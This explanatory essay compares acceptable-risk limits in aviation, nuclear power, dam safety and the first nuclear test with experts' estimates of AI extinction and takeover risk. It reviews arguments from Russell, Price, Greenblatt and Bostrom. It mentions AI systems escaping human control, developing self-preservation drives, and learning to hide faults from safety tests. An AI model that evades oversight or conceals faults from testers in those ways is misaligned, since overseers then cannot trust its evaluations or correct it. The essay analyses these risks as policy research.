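# Acceptable-risk limits in aviation, nuclear power, dam safety and the first nuclear test, compared with estimates of AI takeover risk

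## The two sets of numbers and how to read them

Engineers and regulators in hazardous industries work to risk limits, which are the highest probability or frequency of a stated harm that a regulator, standard or decision-maker allows. Certification rules for large passenger aircraft allow a failure that would destroy the plane to occur about once in a billion flight hours. The usual benchmark for a nuclear reactor is severe damage to the fuel no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. Dam owners in several countries aim to keep the yearly chance of death for the most exposed person downstream under one in 10,000. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set a limit of three in a million on the chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

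Some people who build artificial intelligence have estimated much higher risks of a much larger harm. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Ten percent is a hundred million times the aircraft limit of one in a billion, but much of that gap arises because the aircraft limit covers an hour and Hubinger's estimate covers a decade. If the risk is constant over the roughly 88,000 hours in ten years, 10% comes to about 1.2 in a million per hour, roughly 1,200 times the aircraft limit. The harms still differ in scale, since the limit applies to a single aircraft and Hubinger's estimate to all of humanity.

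### What the AI estimates refer to

People usually call such an estimate their p(doom), short for "probability of doom", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) says it typically means human extinction within the 21st century. Others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. A takeover estimate is a person's stated probability that AI systems permanently take control from humanity, whether or not people survive. Growiec and Prettner point out that a takeover requires only that the AI's objectives conflict with human ones, not that it be hostile, and that people may also hand over decisions voluntarily because that is cheaper.

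The distinction between takeover and deaths matters for any comparison with limits on deaths. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if companies build it without more robust alignment. In that event, "most people could die", Christiano wrote, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Christiano is confident in forecasting takeover under that condition, but much more tentative about deaths.

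Hubinger's figure clearly refers to extinction, while those from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refer to less specific bad outcomes. In July 2023, Amodei put the risk that things go wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%", according to Fortune (2023). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes another remark, in which Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Asked about p(doom) in September 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go really well, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). None of the three remarks includes a time period.

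Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has long put the risk at 10–20%. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He also said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", a remark cited in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has gone as high as 20% according to Axios and 30% according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, said in 2023 that AI had a 20% probability of turning out "catastrophic". That figure is now old, and Bengio has more recently warned of extinction within ten years, according to *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

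The largest survey of the field is also from 2023. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, giving different groups of them three versions of a question about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results.

| Outcome in the question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
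| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers, so "AI researchers say 5%" and "AI researchers say 16%" can both be accurate reports of one question. The loss-of-control wording comes closest to a takeover estimate, but it too combines extinction with disempowerment. The outcome it describes is a special case of the one in the first row, so it cannot be more likely, yet it drew higher numbers. This suggests that wording alone can change the answer by several percentage points. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the question altogether. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and its *FAQ* lists the results as still to come.

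Forecasters who do not work on AI tend to give lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament between subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. The institute's research director discusses these results in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among experts.

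A newer panel from the same institute made its forecasts in May and June 2026, again for the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe of this size a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow. If AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. Harford describes an automated project whose AI forecasters give similar estimates for AI killing roughly a billion people, with less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

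Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how bad an event has to be before it counts. The same 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, reports that a panel of 272 experts, also in 2026, judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. This is easy to misread as a forecast of extinction, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, terrible but far less severe, was enough to qualify as a catastrophe, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

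The estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, at under 0.01% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. (These figures are quoted loosely, and other sources give Yampolskiy 99% or 99.99%.) Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety research. Knowing the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read them.

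The estimates also depend on who is asked. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled 89 people at a Harvard talk on AI extinction, using nearly the same question as the 2023 survey. The median answer was about 50% before the talk and 70% after.

### From a total to an annual risk

Most AI estimates are totals over years or decades, while most limits apply to a single year or hour. Converting one into the other takes a line of algebra. Suppose the disaster has the same chance *p* in every year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*T*. That has to equal 1 − *P*, where *P* is the total probability over the whole span. Solving for *p* gives the annual risk:

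*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

A 25% risk over 10 years is an annual risk of about 2.8%, because 0.75^(1/10) is about 0.972. A 10% risk over 50 years is an annual risk of about 0.2%, because 0.9^(1/50) is about 0.998. When the total risk is small, dividing it by the number of years gives nearly the same answer (2.5% and 0.2% here).

| Estimate | Outcome | Total | Span | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
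| Hubinger, 2026 | All humans killed | over 10% | 10 years | over 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023, median | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 100 years | 0.05% |
| AI researchers, 2023, mean | Extinction or disempowerment | 14.4% | 100 years | 0.16% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Over a tenth of people killed | 10% | about 75 years | 0.14% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Over a tenth of people killed | 2% | about 75 years | 0.03% |

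The table omits Amodei's 25% because it has no time period. Over 10 years it would mean 2.8% a year, and over 50 years about 0.6%. Among the table's low rows, 0.03% a year is still three in 10,000. Only estimates like LeCun's are clearly lower. His 0.01%, spread over 75 years (a span he did not specify), is a little more than one in a million a year.

The formula assumes that the danger is the same every year, which hardly anyone believes about AI. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" but worried about what systems may become if they start to improve themselves, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026). If a 25% risk fell entirely within two years, the risk in each year would be about 13%. An annual figure for AI is therefore an average, which is useful for comparing the sizes of risks but is a poor guide to the danger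 in any particular year.

### The vocabulary of the limits

A probability is the chance that an event happens within a stated period, and it cannot exceed one. A frequency is the number of events per unit of exposure and can be any size, such as 300 fires a year in a city. For rare events the two numbers are nearly equal, so engineers use "a one in 10,000 chance each year" and "once in 10,000 years" interchangeably. Under either description, the event could happen in any year, including the first.

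The unit of exposure matters as much as the number. Aviation limits are set per flight hour. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of a particular kind of failure has a three-in-a-million chance of it each year. Nuclear limits are set per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year, so 400 reactors each exactly at the limit of one in 10,000 would together have about a 4% chance of severe fuel damage somewhere in any year. Dam limits are set per dam-year, and limits on the risk to an individual are set per person-year. For a takeover, the only available unit is a year for the whole world, and because there is only one world, the risk can't be averaged over many cases.

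Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills a particular exposed person. If a dam has a one in 100,000 chance of failing each year, and its failure would kill everyone living below it, each resident's individual risk is one in 100,000, whether ten people live there or 10,000. Societal risk, the chance of accidents that kill many people at once, does change with the size of the town, and regulators judge it separately. They often draw it as an F–N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. An extinction estimate converts directly into individual risk because everyone is exposed. Hubinger's figure implies an average risk of more than 1% a year for each person alive. Converting a takeover estimate also requires a guess about how many people would survive.

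Limits normally apply to residual risk, the risk that remains after all planned safety measures are in place. An aircraft designer, for example, includes backup systems in the calculation. With AI estimates, it is often unclear which safety measures the person has assumed. Christiano's warning applies if alignment does not improve enough, and Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that companies proceed largely unimpeded. Hubinger's 10% seems to be an overall estimate that already accounts for whatever safety work Hubinger expects.

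A risk that meets a limit may still not be acceptable in the everyday sense. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, calls a risk "tolerable" if society will live with it for some benefit, provided that whoever runs the hazard keeps reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable. A "broadly acceptable" risk is so small that people treat it as trivial, and the regulator seldom asks for further reductions. For a member of the public, a risk is normally intolerable above about one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below about one in a million a year.

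People who know both sets of numbers disagree about what follows from them. Some conclude that current AI development is unacceptable, because no hazardous industry is allowed to impose a risk anywhere near as high on the public. Others think the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI, which could be large enough to justify a risk that nobody would accept from an airliner. A third group thinks the numbers are different in kind, because engineers calculate theirs from component tests and accident records, while a p(doom) is one person's judgment about something that has never happened.

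## The view that AI risk far exceeds what any hazardous industry may impose

When Hubinger's estimate became widely known in September 2026, many people reacted as they would to a warning about a plane. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. The campaign group PauseAI asks in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* whether anyone would board a test flight that engineers gave a 14% chance of crashing. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose resignation helped set off the debate, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

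Regulators let a hazardous industry operate only if its risk to the public stays under a limit, and they set stricter limits for worse harms. Proponents of this view argue that extinction should have the strictest limit because it is about as bad as a harm can be. Many people who build AI estimate that its risk exceeds even the loosest limits in use. Proponents conclude that developers should stop making more dangerous systems until they can show that the risk is low enough.

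### Russell's limit for extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has put numbers on this argument. He first argued, in the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) to a US Senate forum, that developers should have to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before release, as the makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines do. He considered further progress towards AI that matches people in every relevant respect an unacceptable risk "with current levels of safety and weak technical understanding".

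Putting the burden of proof on developers makes the argument less dependent on anyone's estimate of the risk. If a company has to show that the risk is low, even an inaccurate estimate of 10% counts against it unless someone can show that the risk is much lower.

In a late 2025 interview with Damian Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell proposed a limit on the chance of extinction. He takes the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown to be one in ten million a year. Because extinction is far worse, he sets its limit lower, between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Whitworth compares these figures with estimates from AI company heads, which range from 10% (Google's Sundar Pichai) to 25% (Amodei). Russell concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

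Russell's ratio is lower than the result of dividing the total risk by his limits. Ten percent divided by one in 100 million is ten million, and 25% divided by one in a billion is 250 million. But the division has to use annual risks. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, which is one million to ten million times Russell's limits. Over a century, it is about 0.1% a year, which is 100,000 to a million times the limits and matches the range he gave. Russell may have had some such span in mind, though he didn't state one. If the danger falls within ten years, as Hubinger's estimate assumes, Russell's ratio is ten times too low.

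He used different numbers in Munich in January 2026. According to Koch in *Germansplaining*, he put the accepted annual risk of a meltdown at one in a million, the risk of extinction that people might accept at one in 100 million, and the risk that some company heads acknowledge at one in ten. He said the world was off by a factor of ten million. This time the ratio is simply one in ten divided by one in 100 million, so it holds only if the 10% risk recurs every year. If the 10% were spread over ten years, the factor would be about a million.

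Russell's most careful wording is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on their safety practices. Russell, one of its eight reviewers, wants companies to prove they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in 100 million, which he says matches the requirement for nuclear reactors. He says they instead admit to risks between 10% and about a third, and can "neither justify nor improve" these figures. This limit applies to loss of control, so it also covers a takeover that leaves people alive. Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025) reports that the reviewers found none of the eight companies had a robust strategy for controlling AI smarter than humans. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that existential safety was still the weakest category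 in the July 2026 edition, and that several panel members have long been worried about advanced AI.

Nuclear requirements are looser than Russell suggests. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a compilation of safety limits from many industries, gives the benchmark for severe fuel damage as one in 10,000 a year in the United States and Japan and one in 100,000 in France, Russia, Finland and Canada. The figures for a large release of radioactive material are lower, and the strictest, in France and Russia, is one in ten million. Russell's starting point therefore matches the strictest limit on a large release rather than the usual limit on severe fuel damage. If he had started from one in 10,000 and tightened it by the same factor of 10 to 100, his limit for extinction would be one in 100,000 to one in a million a year. A 10% risk over ten years, or about 1% a year, would still be 1,000 to 10,000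 times too high, so his conclusion would stand.

His other step, from a meltdown to extinction, is a judgment he does not derive, and it looks lenient. Expected deaths are the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With about eight billion people alive, an extinction risk of one in 100 million a year amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. A meltdown with a yearly chance of one in ten million would have to kill 800 million people to match that. Holding expected deaths constant would therefore require a much lower limit for extinction, and the physicist Adrian Kent has argued for a far stricter bound.

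Russell has gone further, telling Handelsblatt (2026) that rules are effective only if complying with them brings the risk down to an acceptable level, and that for human extinction this level would presumably be "zero". The interviewer objected that countries build weapons without demanding zero risk that whole nations will be destroyed. Russell granted this but replied that governments work hard to keep nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands, while AI companies try to spread their technology as fast and as widely as possible. A limit of exactly zero is hard to defend, because almost any powerful technology could conceivably cause a disaster.

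### The worse the failure, the less likely it must be

In 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to the harms of existing systems. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) replied that the editors had overlooked a basic principle of risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, "the more improbable it needs to be" before anyone can safely disregard it. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it. So people who want to set the risk aside need a much stronger case than people who want to examine it, even if both sides include experts.

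Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. Price thinks commercial aviation is a better standard for a technology that might kill billions. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. He offers this rate as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

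The bound is crude. It uses the rate airlines achieve, three accidents a year across some 36 million flights, rather than a limit set by a regulator. Price also doesn't say what would count as one flight for AI. A 10% takeover estimate is a million times his bound if creating superintelligence counts as a single flight. If each new model counts as a flight, the bound applies to each model separately, and the total permitted risk grows with the number of models.

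Price also switches between two thresholds. His principle concerns when a risk is too small to deserve attention, whereas his aviation figure concerns how much risk is acceptable. British regulators separate these questions, since they allow some risks but still ask operators to keep reducing them. A one in 10,000 chance of extinction would clearly deserve attention, but showing that nobody may take that risk requires a further argument.

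One objection to Price's principle is that it would forbid almost everything, because someone can always describe a disaster so large that even a minute probability of it seems to matter. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by threatening an astronomically large harm that is almost certainly invented. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general, and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he thinks the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are "very far from tiny".

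This reply works as long as leading researchers keep giving estimates of several percent. It also means that the case against current AI development hardly needs Price's principle about improbable catastrophes, since ordinary caution is enough to reject a one-in-ten risk. The principle would start to matter if estimates fell to one in 100,000, and Price leaves open how low they could go before it stopped applying.

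### AI on a refinery's risk matrix

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* explains a standard way that engineers in industry combine the size of a harm with its probability. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer wrote it, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates halting the development of superintelligence, published it in December 2025. The views in it are the engineer's own, not the institute's.

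The method uses a table called a risk matrix. One side lists probabilities, normally per year, in steps of ten (one in ten, one in 100 and so on). The other lists consequences in order of severity, from first aid to death. Assessors put each hazard in the cell where its probability and consequence meet, and the cell's colour indicates what to do about it. A well-run American oil company might tolerate an orange risk, under close watch, until it can make repairs. If nobody can reduce a red risk, even temporarily, the company might shut down the whole plant.

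The highest risk the industry routinely accepts from a single source is, very roughly, a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing one person. The engineer points out that this is close to an average American's yearly chance of dying in a car crash. People sometimes accept much higher risks. NASA's threshold for a crewed mission is a one in 270 chance of killing the crew, but astronauts know the danger and choose to fly. For accidents that could kill hundreds or thousands of people outside the plant, companies extend the risk matrix and add several independent layers of protection. They don't start the operation unless they can establish its safety to the required level of confidence.

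To place AI on the matrix, the engineer considers the worst credible scenario, as a refinery assessor would. An assessor would count an exploding reactor vessel as credible, but not a meteor strike. For AI, the engineer takes human extinction as the worst credible case and uses the 2023 survey's medians of 5% and 10% as its probability, despite thinking it much more likely. Ordinary matrices have no row for human extinction, so the engineer draws a larger one, and AI falls far inside the red zone.

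The essay also gives reasons to be cautious about the placement. The survey's figures are total risks from a whole field, whereas the matrix is for the annual risk of a particular project. The placement also leaves out the benefits of AI that does what people want, and it leaves out future people, whose lives AI might improve or prevent. The engineer answers that even if such corrections lowered the probability by several factors of ten, the risk would still be in a region that perhaps nobody has entered since the Manhattan Project, when Compton reportedly set his limit of three in a million. This answers the first reservation fairly well, but it is less convincing on benefits, because a large enough benefit could change how much risk is acceptable without changing the probability.

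The engineer's most practical demand in the essay is that AI companies estimate the risk that remains after safety measures, as mature industries routinely do. Before approving a project, managers in those industries want to know the risk without safety measures, the measures proposed and the residual risk. The engineer wrote that no major AI company had published anything like a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its own work. The physicist Max Tegmark and three students have made a related proposal, reported in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control.

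The engineer attempts a rough version of the calculation. An international ban on superintelligence might reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. The engineer makes clear that these factors are guesses. At their most optimistic, they would together reduce a 5% risk to 50 in a million, still about 17 times Compton's limit. Low figures from the companies, if they ever publish any, may also be untrustworthy. When an AI system misbehaves in a test, people can see the fault and investigate it. If developers then train the system to pass the test, they may teach it to hide the fault, which lowers the measured risk without lowering the real risk.

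### How far an estimate would have to fall

For readers who think Hubinger's and Amodei's estimates are far too pessimistic, the table helps show how much lower they would have to be for AI to meet an industrial limit. It compares four estimates, each treated as a ten-year total, with three annual limits. One in 10,000 is the American reactor benchmark and roughly Britain's ceiling for a member of the public. One in a million is about where Britain's broadly acceptable range begins, and one in 100 million is the looser end of Russell's range for extinction.

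| Total over ten years | Annual risk | Against 1 in 10,000 | Against 1 in a million | Against 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.8% | 280 times the limit | 28,000 times | 2.8 million times |
| 10% | 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1 million times |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | about equal | 100 times | 10,000 times |

An estimate would have to be about 0.1% or lower over ten years to meet even the loosest of these limits, and regulators did not design that limit for risks that could kill everyone. The ten-year total would have to be about one in 100,000 to meet the limit of one in a million a year, and one in ten million to meet Russell's. If the same totals covered a century instead, every multiple in the table would be about ten times smaller.

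Some estimates also apply only if companies reach their goal. In the Handelsblatt interview, Russell described the company heads' figures as the chance of extinction if they succeed in building AI that surpasses people. He gave a 25% chance that the necessary breakthroughs would come before investors lost patience. Multiplying a 10% risk by that 25% gives 2.5%, which lowers the multiples by a factor of four. That reduction is small compared with a gap of 100 times or more. Russell also made his forecast in January 2026, before most of the year's advances.

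A few forecasts come close to the limits. Spread over 75 years, LeCun's estimate is at most about one in a million a year, which could still be about 130 times Russell's limit. The 2026 expert panel's lowest figure is a 0.08% chance by 2030 of a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or a little under 0.02% a year. If such a disaster killed exactly one person in ten, each person's risk of dying in it would be less than one in 50,000 a year, which regulators could tolerate from a factory. People with estimates this low can reasonably say that AI passes some of the tests, at least for individual risk, though people who expect rapid progress and give estimates of several percent can't say the same.

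Actual risks as high as those in the upper rows are rare in engineering, and people who discover one usually treat it as an emergency. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* includes the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper whose design flaw gave it a one in 16 chance of collapsing each year. The engineers considered this unacceptable and had the building strengthened. A 25% risk of AI takeover over ten years is a little under half as high per year, but the harm would be far larger.

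The same compilation warns about using these limits as targets for AI. Companies should not produce "clever arguments" for a low p(doom), and regulators should not ask for low probabilities that nobody can really support. According to the compilation, most industrial standards aim for the failure to basically never happen, and abundant caution matters more than a perfectly calibrated estimate. This is in tension with Russell's demand for proof of one in 100 million, since a company that had to produce that number might well do so without making anything safer.

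### Safety plans that leave a large risk

Several proposals for making AI safe would leave a risk that these industries would not allow. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) describes five plans, each requiring less political will than the last. Under Plan A, governments cooperate internationally to allow about ten years for safety work. Under Plan C, a leading company uses its head start of two to nine months for that work. Plan D relies on a small team with limited computing power inside a company, and Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

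These are estimates of residual risk, the kind of figure that the former ExxonMobil engineer asked companies to publish. No regulator would license a reactor whose operator expected a 7% chance of a major disaster after taking every planned precaution. Spread over Plan A's ten years, 7% is about 0.7% a year, or 70 times the limit of one in 10,000. The criticism is strongest for minimal plans such as D, but even the most ambitious plan on the list exceeds the limit.

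People who write plans for managing AI risk don't usually claim that their plans would reduce it to the level allowed in hazardous industries. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft strategy for a responsible company under Plan C, with competitors between one and twelve months behind. The roadmap says that the plan "doesn't ensure a high degree of safety" and that its most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. It recommends proceeding in some situations despite substantial risk, on the grounds that the risks from outside the company are higher still. The plan is meant as advice on how to use limited resources, and the roadmap predicts that companies will act much less reasonably in practice.

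So the people who wrote the plan and its critics are answering different questions. An operator who can't make a reactor safe can leave it switched off, which removes the danger from that reactor. But a company that stops building AI may only hand the lead to a less careful competitor. If so, a plan with a terrible residual risk can still be the best one available to a single company. That would not make the risk acceptable, and it is a weak excuse for a government, which can stop all the companies under its authority at once. This is why Russell directs his complaint at governments. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) reports Russell's view that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to disarm but can't do so alone, and that governments commit "a total dereliction of duty" by letting them gamble with everyone's lives.

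The reply also depends on the outside danger being as great as the roadmap claims. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* rejects the idea that humanity faces some other threat from which only superintelligence could save it. The roadmap cites a narrower danger, that someone else will build the same technology with less care. A company that invokes this danger has an obvious interest in believing in it, and the roadmap itself warns about self-serving arguments of this kind.

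They also discuss an option they call "self immolation", in which the leading company stops increasing its models' capabilities, lets competitors overtake it and puts all its resources into safety. The sacrifice would show governments that the company's fears were sincere, and the company could offer its methods to whoever takes the lead. They think company heads are unlikely to permit this, but find it quite plausible that people will look back on it as the obviously right choice, much as it was right to refuse to take part in the Holocaust even when someone else would have stepped in.

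## The view that large benefits can justify a high risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that nobody has a safe alternative to building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. Switching off a nuclear reactor, by contrast, leaves its neighbours about as safe as they were before it was built. In reply to the title of the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades.

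Russell and others have compared the race to build AI to Russian roulette, in which the player risks death for nothing. Bostrom thinks it is more like heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, but the risk adds up, and the patient may have only months left. An operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death but offers many healthy years if it succeeds. Whether and when to operate depends on how long the patient would otherwise live, how much time the operation would add and whether a better surgeon may soon be available.

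### The life-expectancy model

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch goes well, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, because 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

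(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Much smaller benefits would still justify a large risk. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, which holds for any risk below one in three. A 10% risk would break even if a successful launch added about four and a half years to the average life, and a 25% risk would break even if it added a little over 13.

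The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the values of a year of life before and after. With death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and no change in quality, the formula again gives a threshold of 97%. If people gained only 20 years but life became twice as good, the threshold would be 67%.

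Bostrom has since told critics that he was not endorsing a 97% chance of extinction, though many readers understandably thought so because a table in the article labels these thresholds "acceptable AI-risk". The simple model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching raises average life expectancy at any risk up to 97%. It leaves out how the gains are distributed, and it treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom says in the article that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

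The model's *x* is a probability of extinction, so it can't be compared directly with a takeover estimate. Bostrom thinks the tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence could be higher than that of extinction, because such a system might not kill everyone. But some critics point out that survivors could end up in permanent servitude or suffering, which might be worse than death. The model doesn't include such outcomes.

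### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone surgery. Bostrom's next model assumes that safety research steadily reduces the risk of a launch while people continue to die of ordinary causes. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, expected remaining life with a launch after *t* years is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well and the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch:

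*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105, and the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and a little over nine years for a starting risk of 50%.

In both cases, the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of work would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die of ordinary causes during that year, and roughly four-fifths of them would have survived the launch. These deaths offset the reduction in risk, so further delay has no net benefit in the model.

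The results change if people care less about years in the distant future. Economists represent this with a discount rate, which reduces the value of a benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a discount rate of 3%, the risk threshold for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to about 44%. The table shows the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives at that rate. The last column, calculated from the same model, shows the risk that remains at launch when waiting is better than launching immediately.

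| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | Risk at launch after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | Never launch | – |
| 1% | None | None | 29 years | 37% |
| 10% | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

The risk at each of these launches is far above any industrial limit. In the model, launch would be delayed until the risk fell to one in 10,000 only if safety work halved the risk about once a day.

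In a more elaborate model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, followed by diminishing returns. In many cases, the best strategy in this model is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He then adds safety tests, which a riskier system is more likely to fail. The tests help to identify very risky systems but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

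He doubts that governments would carry out a pause well. A ban might drive research into secret military programmes or less careful countries. Computing power might build up during the ban and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He is more favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its head start, since this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up.

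### Future generations

Many of the objections concern which people the calculation includes. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway and ignores those whose existence depends on the choice. On this view, extinction is bad because about eight billion people would die early, and the loss of all later generations does not make it worse.

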